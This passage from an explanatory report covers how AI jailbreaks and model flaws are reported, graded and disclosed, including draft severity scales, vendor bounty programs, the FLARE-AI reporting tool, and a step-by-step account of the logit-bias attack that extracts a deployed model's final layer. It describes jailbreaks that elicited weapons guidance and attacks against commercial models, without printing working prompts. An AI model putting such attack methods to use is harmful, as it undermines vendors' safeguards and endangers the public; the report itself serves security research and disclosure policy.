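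Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The fix came faster than OpenAI's 2023 description of model flaws might suggest, but the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline.

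When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks in the model on HackerOne, another company that manages bug reports. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the HackerOne channel's terms as unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other vendors whose models it affects. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

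### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was and had no common scale for measuring it. For ordinary software flaws, vendors and governments can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a similar system for cyber jailbreaks, which rates each jailbreak on four criteria.

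| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill with language models and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
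| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, even if it is easy to use and widely known.

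Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall over time without any change in the model. It can also rise if somebody posts the technique online, because that raises its discoverability score.

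Reviewers may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it if, for example, the model has found a critical new flaw in common software or the developer has no quick remedy. This prevents a vendor from marking down an embarrassing result after adding up the scores. The vendor can still choose low scores, however, and the draft does not provide for an outside judge.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, that jailbreak would score close to zero for capability gain and so rank near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic had made much the same argument against the government's order, and its draft gives that point the most weight. The criterion is still defensible, because a jailbreak that only gives attackers what a free scanner gives them is less urgent than one that gives them something new.

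The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar draft scale in November 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It rates capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3 each. The first two measure how severe a jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely attackers are to use it. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards, and 3 for scope if it works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of attack. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

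Both drafts cover only cyberattacks, so neither scale includes jailbreaks that extract instructions for a chemical weapon or make a chatbot print people's phone numbers.

### Where five companies accept jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the companies' reporting channels in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report a jailbreak. Both have experience making such reports, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. The table gives the terms of the two companies' programs, and the details of Anthropic's two programs come from the survey.

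| Program | Accepts | Payment | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Ordinary security flaws, no jailbreaks | Up to $100,000 | Details after OpenAI gives permission |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection and other abuse risks, no jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 | The same |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks, from accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing, under the NDA |
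| Anthropic weapons bounty | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from accepted applicants | A bounty | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, from anyone | None | Findings, once the timing is agreed |

According to the survey, neither company's NDA clearly allows a participant to warn other vendors. If a universal jailbreak works on both companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one may be unable to tell the other. The companies have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders cannot see how much they share.

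OpenAI's pages confirm what the survey reports about its NDA. On two other points, OpenAI looks somewhat better than the survey suggests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask vendors to replace contests lasting a month or two with year-round programs, and OpenAI had made this change for biological risks a few weeks before they published. They also warn that safe harbor may not clearly apply to jailbreak research, but OpenAI's earlier rules explicitly extended it to research on model flaws. A student testing another company's chatbot may well have no such promise.

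Google, Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws, according to the survey. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user can mark a reply as unsafe with a thumbs-down, but gets no acknowledgment and can't describe the method that produced the reply. A separate form for legal complaints includes a warning that Google may take no action.

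SpaceXAI directs reports of model flaws to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of several harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for making a chemical weapon. By August 2026, he had received only an automated response. This is his account of a single report, and the company may have acted on it without telling him. xAI also did not acknowledge the report from the researchers who extracted books from Grok 3.

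FAR.AI can get developers to listen through its contacts inside the companies, but it has little control over how they respond. In Gleave's experience, developers dispute how severe a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

### One report through FLARE-AI

A flaw in one chatbot often affects others, so a researcher may want to report it to a dozen organizations. Filling in all their forms could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). On July 1, 2026, Longpre, who had led the call for a safe harbor two years earlier, and his colleagues released FLARE-AI, a free, open-source website that turns one description of a flaw into a report for everyone concerned. They had first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the systems asked for different information and used incompatible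 categories of harm.

People who report a chatbot problem on FLARE-AI do not have to decide whether it is a security vulnerability, a privacy incident or something else. For example, a pharmacist who doesn't know how to classify a problem could still report it. She might ask a chatbot for a sample prescription form, see it filled in with what looks like a real patient's name and address, and then get the same patient from two other companies' chatbots.

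She chooses to file a new report. The first of eight steps has three questions, and her answers to the first two determine which later questions she sees. This step also asks about child sexual abuse material. If her report involved such material, the site would reject it and direct her to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the material is a crime.

She then fills in six required fields. She can also answer up to 30 optional ones, though the site shows only those relevant to her case. The required part is short because people like her might give up on a long form. The optional fields give companies the detail they need to judge how urgent a problem is.

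In the last step, the site suggests recipients based on what she has written. These might be the three chatbot companies, a coordinator such as CERT/CC and a public database of AI incidents. She can change the selection. The site then produces her report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read, and she downloads a copy.

The current demo gives the pharmacist a finished report and a list of organizations that should receive it, but sends it only to the few that have agreed to accept reports this way. Zhu and colleagues don't name them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as sending reports directly into CERT/CC's process. That may be true, but the system doesn't yet send reports directly to most recipients. Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to accept its reports, so the pharmacist may still have to find the right address at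 each company and send her report herself.

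## The dispute over publishing model flaws

A researcher who knows where to report a flaw still has to decide when to publish it and in how much detail. Researchers and vendors hold four main positions on these questions. They disagree partly about facts, such as how quickly a vendor can repair a model, and the cases since 2023 provide some evidence on such points.

### What each side wants

Supporters of coordinated disclosure with a deadline want to treat a model flaw much like a software flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this approach as a compromise that researchers and vendors reached only after a long struggle. They add that a finder could still warn other affected parties privately during the embargo. Vendors also set deadlines when they report flaws themselves. When Meta reports a flaw in another company's code, it expects a response within 21 days and may publish the flaw if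 it hears nothing. It allows 90 days for a fix or a sign of progress. However, Meta's own program does not accept reports of jailbreaks.

Bruce Schneier, the best-known defender of full disclosure, argued in *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007) that "public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security". He wrote that secrecy protects people only if attackers can't find a flaw by themselves and companies will spend money on fixing flaws that nobody knows about, and he considers both assumptions false. He had already made this case about door locks in *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003), after a researcher named Blaze rediscovered a century-old attack on master-key systems, in which one key opens many locks. Some designs were immune, but few people bought them, because customers didn't understand the risk and locksmiths knowingly went on selling the weak ones. Schneier was writing about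 locks and software, so his argument needs testing before anyone applies it to chatbots.

OpenAI and Anthropic require lasting confidentiality in their bounty programs for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks that have been resolved. The case for confidentiality is that a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, and that a jailbreak one vendor has blocked may still work on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements go too far, but they accept that the danger is real. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members to use jailbreaks to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

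Google holds that disclosure programs are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks. It gave its reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, about a year after it began paying for reports of flaws in its AI products in October 2023. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so Google finds the harm hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case preventing them all may be infeasible.

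In October 2025, Google started a separate bounty program for AI and again left jailbreaks out. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google vice presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) asked people to report "content-based safety concerns" through the feedback buttons in Google's products. They said the buttons record details, such as the model version, that staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google told researchers it did not think a reward program was right for content problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the company's statement that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

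Google's slogan for the flaws it pays for is "we buy bugs, not silence", and the company asks only for reasonable notice before publication. Someone who reports a jailbreak with a feedback button has signed no confidentiality agreement and has no set date to wait for before publishing. Google's policy may therefore encourage people to publish the flaws the company considers hardest to fix.

### Fixing a flaw before the embargo ends

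A 90-day embargo makes sense if vendors can do something useful in that time, and they usually can. OpenAI blocked Dropbox's variant of the word-repetition attack within five days, and Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon researchers' jailbreak in less than three weeks. These repairs blocked particular exploits but left the underlying vulnerabilities in place. The procedure for extracting whole books still worked on some systems when its 90 days ended.

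Google and its critics are therefore talking about different fixes. Google is probably right that no vendor can find and block every possible jailbreak, but a vendor can usually block one it knows about, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say. They also say that some methods let a vendor block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, a vendor gains from each report even if people never stop finding new jailbreaks.

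An embargo that lasts until the vendor fixes the underlying vulnerability might never end. A deadline prevents that, but researchers then sometimes publish a method that still works. This was tolerable when the method extracted text from novels, but it would not be if the method produced instructions for making a nerve agent.

Vendors may also need much of the embargo just to confirm a report. Google's staff complained that when they can't reproduce a flaw, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, a tester who tries 100 times has a 37 percent chance of missing the flaw, and she needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. After the repair, she would need about 300 more attempts without seeing the flaw to be fairly confident that the rate had fallen below one in a hundred.

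Google's own figures suggest that this difficulty is manageable. In the first year of its reporting program, the company received over 140 reports about its AI products and made changes in response to about one in six, a rate similar to that for its other products. But the program excluded jailbreaks, which may be harder to confirm.

### Stealing the last layer of a model

Vendors can fix some flaws in AI products without changing the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted part of a deployed model, and the vendors responded by changing the interface. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind and one member worked at OpenAI. Both companies keep the size and design of their leading models secret.

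A language model processes its input in many layers. Just before choosing a token, it has a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector, that contains everything it has computed about what should come next. The length of this list, h, is the model's width. The final layer turns the hidden vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden vector

W is a table of weights with one row for each token and h columns. A further step converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

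Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of only four words. For a hidden vector (a, b), each word's row of W determines how a and b combine to give the word's score. The table shows the scores for three prompts.

| Word | Row of W | Score | Prompt A: (1, 2) | Prompt B: (3, 1) | Prompt C: (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | a | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| no | 0, 1 | b | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | a + b | 3 | 4 | 10 |
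| never | 2, −1 | 2a − b | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider sees the scores but not W or the hidden vectors. The scores for prompts A and B are independent, because neither list is a multiple of the other. But the list for prompt C is twice the list for A plus the list for B:

2 × (1, 2, 3, 0) + (3, 1, 4, 5) = (5, 5, 10, 5)

Every other prompt would also produce a mixture of lists A and B. The model has only two numbers to vary, a and b, so its four scores can vary in only two independent ways. An outsider who collects lists and counts only those that are not mixtures of earlier ones will never count more than two, which is the model's width.

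The same is true of a real model. However many tokens it knows, its lists of scores lie in a space of at most h dimensions, and slightly more than h random prompts are almost always enough to reveal them all. Computers round their numbers, so in practice no list is an exact mixture of others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the independent directions in a set of lists and measure how much the lists vary along each one. Rounding produces only tiny variation, so the measurements drop sharply after the last real direction. For an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions. For the smallest GPT-2, the researchers found 757 directions instead of the official 768, and concluded that the model effectively used only that many dimensions.

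No vendor they knew of showed customers the full list of scores. But OpenAI's interface for programmers returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer could add to the scores of chosen tokens. A programmer might use a negative bias to stop a model from using a certain word. The researchers used a large positive bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the model's own favorite. They could then calculate

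token's score − favorite's score = token's log probability − favorite's log probability − bias

If a token scores 5 less than the highest-scoring token, a bias of 20 puts it 15 ahead. Subtracting the bias from that lead gives the true difference, 15 − 20 = −5. Differences are enough because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

To find a width of 1,024, an attacker needs slightly more than 1,024 scores for each of slightly more than 1,024 prompts, or over a million scores. At four scores per query, that takes at least 260,000 queries. The queries were very short, and Carlini and colleagues put the total cost at about a dollar. The table gives their costs for five OpenAI models, including estimates for attacks they chose not to carry out.

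| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The attack recovers W only up to a change of coordinates. In the toy model, an outsider can't tell whether the hidden numbers are a and b or a + b and a − b, because either pair gives the same scores with a suitable W. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for this layer alone, though its width gives a rough idea of the model's total size. They doubted that anyone could extend the attack directly to the rest of the model, because the steps before the last layer are not simple multiplications.

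The researchers gave their timeline in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had thought of the method in 2020 but did not realize until October 2023 that it would work on commercial products. In December they notified every vulnerable service they knew of, as well as several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked there. OpenAI, which had given them permission to attack its models, confirmed the widths they found. It asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, so they withheld those figures and deleted the data. Google changed its interface after 90 days, OpenAI changed its own on March 3, 2024, and the researchers published their paper that month.

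Both companies restricted queries that combine a logit bias with a request for log probabilities. This made the attack about ten times as expensive but did not completely prevent it. Even without seeing probabilities, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed equals the difference between that token's score and the top score. Removing the logit bias option would have stopped the attack, but customers had legitimate uses for it. Anthropic had never offered the option, so its models were not vulnerable.

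Another team found the same leak independently. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. Carlini's team had agreed to withhold the confirmed number at OpenAI's request. Finlayson's team measured a width of between 4,600 and 4,650 from nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities, which they had collected in February 2024, before OpenAI changed its interface. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two and errors in the data could only have raised the measurement.

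Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the leak a feature. The space containing the scores differs for each model, so customers can use it to detect an unannounced update or to catch a company selling someone else's open model as its own. They argued that these benefits outweighed the harm to vendors and that vendors did not need to change their practices. Vendors and users can therefore disagree about whether something is a flaw.

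### Whether publication helps attackers

Schneier's argument assumes that attackers can find flaws without help, and for some model flaws they clearly can. Several people noticed the effect of repeated words in August 2023, while Nasr and colleagues were preparing their report to OpenAI. Carlini and colleagues likewise cite the paper by Finlayson's team as evidence that others would have discovered the stealing attack. But nobody can estimate from such cases how often flaws are rediscovered, because criminals do not publish their findings and the cases leave out flaws that only one team found.

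Publication can still help attackers by explaining what others have seen but not understood, as it did with ChatGPT's strange text. A paper saves an attacker little work if the jailbreak combines well-known tricks, but a great deal if specialists took months to find the flaw.

Some evidence suggests that companies neglect flaws reported to them privately. OpenAI dismissed Johann Rehberger's report about data leaking through images and acted only after he published, and xAI sent only an automated reply when Barton-Cooper reported a chemical weapons jailbreak. But OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after a confidential report from researchers who planned to publish. These cases support giving companies a deadline before publication at least as strongly as they support publishing immediately.

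Another test, drawn from Schneier's example of locks, is whether the people at risk can use the information. A shop owner who reads that her locks are weak can buy better ones, and a company that reads about a leak in ChatGPT can stop giving it customer records. But people who might be poisoned can't protect themselves by reading about a jailbreak. This is the best reason to treat weapons jailbreaks differently. It justifies withholding the prompt and the model's answers, but not the fact that a vendor's safeguards failed.

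Too much secrecy may also drive researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of signing an agreement. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign one to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when they might not be paid. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

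### Who should hear about a shared flaw

A report to one vendor may leave others exposed, since strings that Zou and colleagues developed on an open model also worked on chatbots from OpenAI and Google. Carlini and colleagues set a good example by notifying even companies that seemed safe. Confidentiality agreements may prevent participants in OpenAI's or Anthropic's program for finding weapons-related jailbreaks from doing the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these agreements to allow disclosure to other affected vendors and to governments. The same problem occurs with ordinary software, as when Parameter published its attack on ChatGPT before MathLive had changed its default setting.

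Telling more people increases the risk of a leak. If a finder writes to 12 companies and each has a 2 percent chance of leaking the details during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent. That risk hardly matters for a flaw that exposes a model's width. For a weapons jailbreak, a finder could reasonably send a general warning to every company and the working prompt only to those whose models she has tested.

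Embargoes are less effective for open models. A developer can train the next version to resist a jailbreak, but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting 90 days to publish a jailbreak protects users of those copies only while attackers don't know the method.

### How much detail science needs

Other researchers need enough detail to check a result, but this doesn't always require publishing everything about a product. Carlini and colleagues described their whole stealing attack and tested it on open models whose widths were already public, including the largest LLaMA, for which the attack was off by at most 2 in 8,192. Readers could repeat that test, so withholding the GPT-3.5 widths did very little harm to science.

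Jailbreaks are harder to publish safely because the method itself is dangerous. Wei and colleagues described their strongest attacks only in general terms, while Zou and colleagues released their code, which let anyone check their work or misuse it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let finders describe their work at a high level once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

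A high-level account can include the numbers that matter most to outsiders, such as how many requests the jailbreak worked on, how many attempts it took and how long the vendor needed to block it. But readers have to take some of the analysis on trust, and mistakes are easy to miss. Cooper was able to challenge Liu and colleagues' headline figure because they had published how they counted matches. If they had reported only the percentage, the challenge would have been much weaker. Where full publication is too dangerous, a vendor could let an independent expert examine the prompts and results under a confidentiality agreement and publish a judgment on the method.

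### Who should grade severity

Vendors now rate the severity of most reports themselves, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that vendors have a reason to rate them too low. AI companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Even when a vendor acts in good faith, a low rating can delay a patch, as it may have done with Google's Pixel 9. People who find flaws have the opposite incentive, since a severe flaw brings them more money and attention.

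Severity grades depend largely on what an attacker could have done without the flaw. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers from its bounty if they were already available online, and Anthropic's draft scale applies a similar test. But this test requires someone to judge what existing tools can do, and a vendor that does so in private can dismiss almost any report. Governments can misjudge severity too, as the US government may have done with Fable 5.

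Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each vendor to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to tell whether a finding counts as severe. A finder who disagreed with the vendor's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The vendor could still overrule the expert, but only with its leaders' approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

### An independent clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse handle jailbreak reports for all the leading companies. It would do four things:

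- **Accept reports.** It would take them all year from users and researchers, after checking who the senders were.
- **Grade them.** It would use one rubric, written with input from the vendors, and ask outside specialists to check dangerous answers.
- **Coordinate the response.** It would notify every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo and help vendors share their defenses.
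- **Pay and publish.** Vendors would fund the rewards. After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help finders publish with credit, and it would release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

The proposed clearinghouse is modeled on CERT/CC, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave list four other organizations with overlapping proposals, including CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum. Someone who finds a flaw could warn every affected company with one report, and outsiders could compare companies using grades that the companies had not given themselves. Individual vendors can't do either well on their own.

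However, vendors may not join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that FLARE-AI, the reporting tool they regard as a first step, depends on companies choosing to take part. They also describe a reason for companies to stay away. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its model's risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence in court. A clearinghouse would create such a record, with the date of every report and the vendor's response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect liability and regulation to push companies toward taking part, but a company's lawyers could see them as reasons to stay out.

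The remaining objections are this author's own. CERT/CC can put pressure on a slow vendor because it publishes after 45 days whether or not there is a patch. A clearinghouse could not credibly threaten to publish a working jailbreak for chemical weapons. It could instead publish only the vendor, the product and the deadline, as Project Zero does in its early notices. That would embarrass a company that ignored reports, but it would not help anyone attack the company's model.

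A central store of jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for thieves, because a single theft could give them working attacks on every company's models. Breaking into one vendor would give them mostly attacks on that vendor's products. Stolen software flaws are much less useful once users have installed a patch, but a jailbreak that a vendor has blocked may work again after a small change, as Dropbox's variant of the word-repetition attack did. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by deleting each prompt once all affected vendors had confirmed a fix. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that it host shared datasets for training filters, which would mean keeping many of the prompts. Leaving those datasets with the vendors would be safer.

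Funding could compromise the clearinghouse's independence, since vendors would pay the rewards and help write the rubric that determines them. They could pay into a fixed fund each year so a lower grade would not save them money. Identity checks would deter some finders who prefer to remain anonymous, and those people might keep posting jailbreaks publicly. Gleave also has a professional interest in the plan, because a clearinghouse might hire specialists for the kind of testing FAR.AI does, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

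The proposal is strongest for dangerous jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because no vendor is responsible for warning its competitors. For a flaw in a single product, a vendor could get most of the same benefits by accepting reports all year, publishing its rubric and letting finders describe their work after a fix. None of these steps requires a central store, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask vendors to take them first.
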